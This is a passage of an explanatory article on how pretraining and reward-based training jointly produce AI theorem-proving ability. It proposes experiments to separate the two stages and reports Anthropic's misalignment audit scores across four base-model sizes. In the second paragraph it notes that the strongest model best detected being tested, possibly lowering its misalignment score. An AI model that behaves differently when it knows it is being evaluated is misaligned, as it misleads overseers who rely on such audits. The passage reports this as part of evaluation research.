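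Nobody has shown one of these base models proving such a theorem before any training by reward. Pachocki also writes in the post that letting a model reason first does not lower its perplexity, so the loss barely reflects the skill of working at a problem for a long time, checking and starting again. Most plausibly, pretraining and training by reward multiply each other's effects. A better base model makes a successful attempt likely enough for a reward to find it, and the reward then makes such attempts common. Mathematics is also close to the best case for this kind of training, so the proofs are weak evidence of what reward adds to writing or advice.

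If the stages do multiply, a developer can reach the same ability with different mixtures of them, and Kaplan thinks the mixture matters for safety. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic gave four models of different sizes the same later training, then audited them for misaligned behaviour. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 from the weakest base model to the strongest. Kaplan argues that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training, while heavy reinforcement learning amplifies any flaw in thousands of environments. He calls the evidence preliminary. The strongest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, which could have made its score misleadingly low.

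An experiment with four models could separate the contributions of the base model and training by reward. A developer would train copies of an old and a new base model with both an old and a new reward programme, then allow each resulting model the same amount of computing per answer. If the new programme made the old base model a good prover, training by reward would deserve most of the credit. If it helped only the new base model, neither stage alone would explain the success. OpenAI and Anthropic have presumably kept the models they would need.

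To test whether reward adds abilities, the same developer could have the base model attempt theorems proved after its training data ended, with a proof checker to rule out lucky guesses. A few worked examples would teach it the format. The developer would then compare how many attempts it needs with how many are needed by versions trained for increasing lengths of time. If the base model needs a hundred times as many attempts, it has the ability but uses it badly. If it still hasn't succeeded after a million attempts, and the trained model succeeds within ten, then saying that training "surfaced" an existing ability would explain little.
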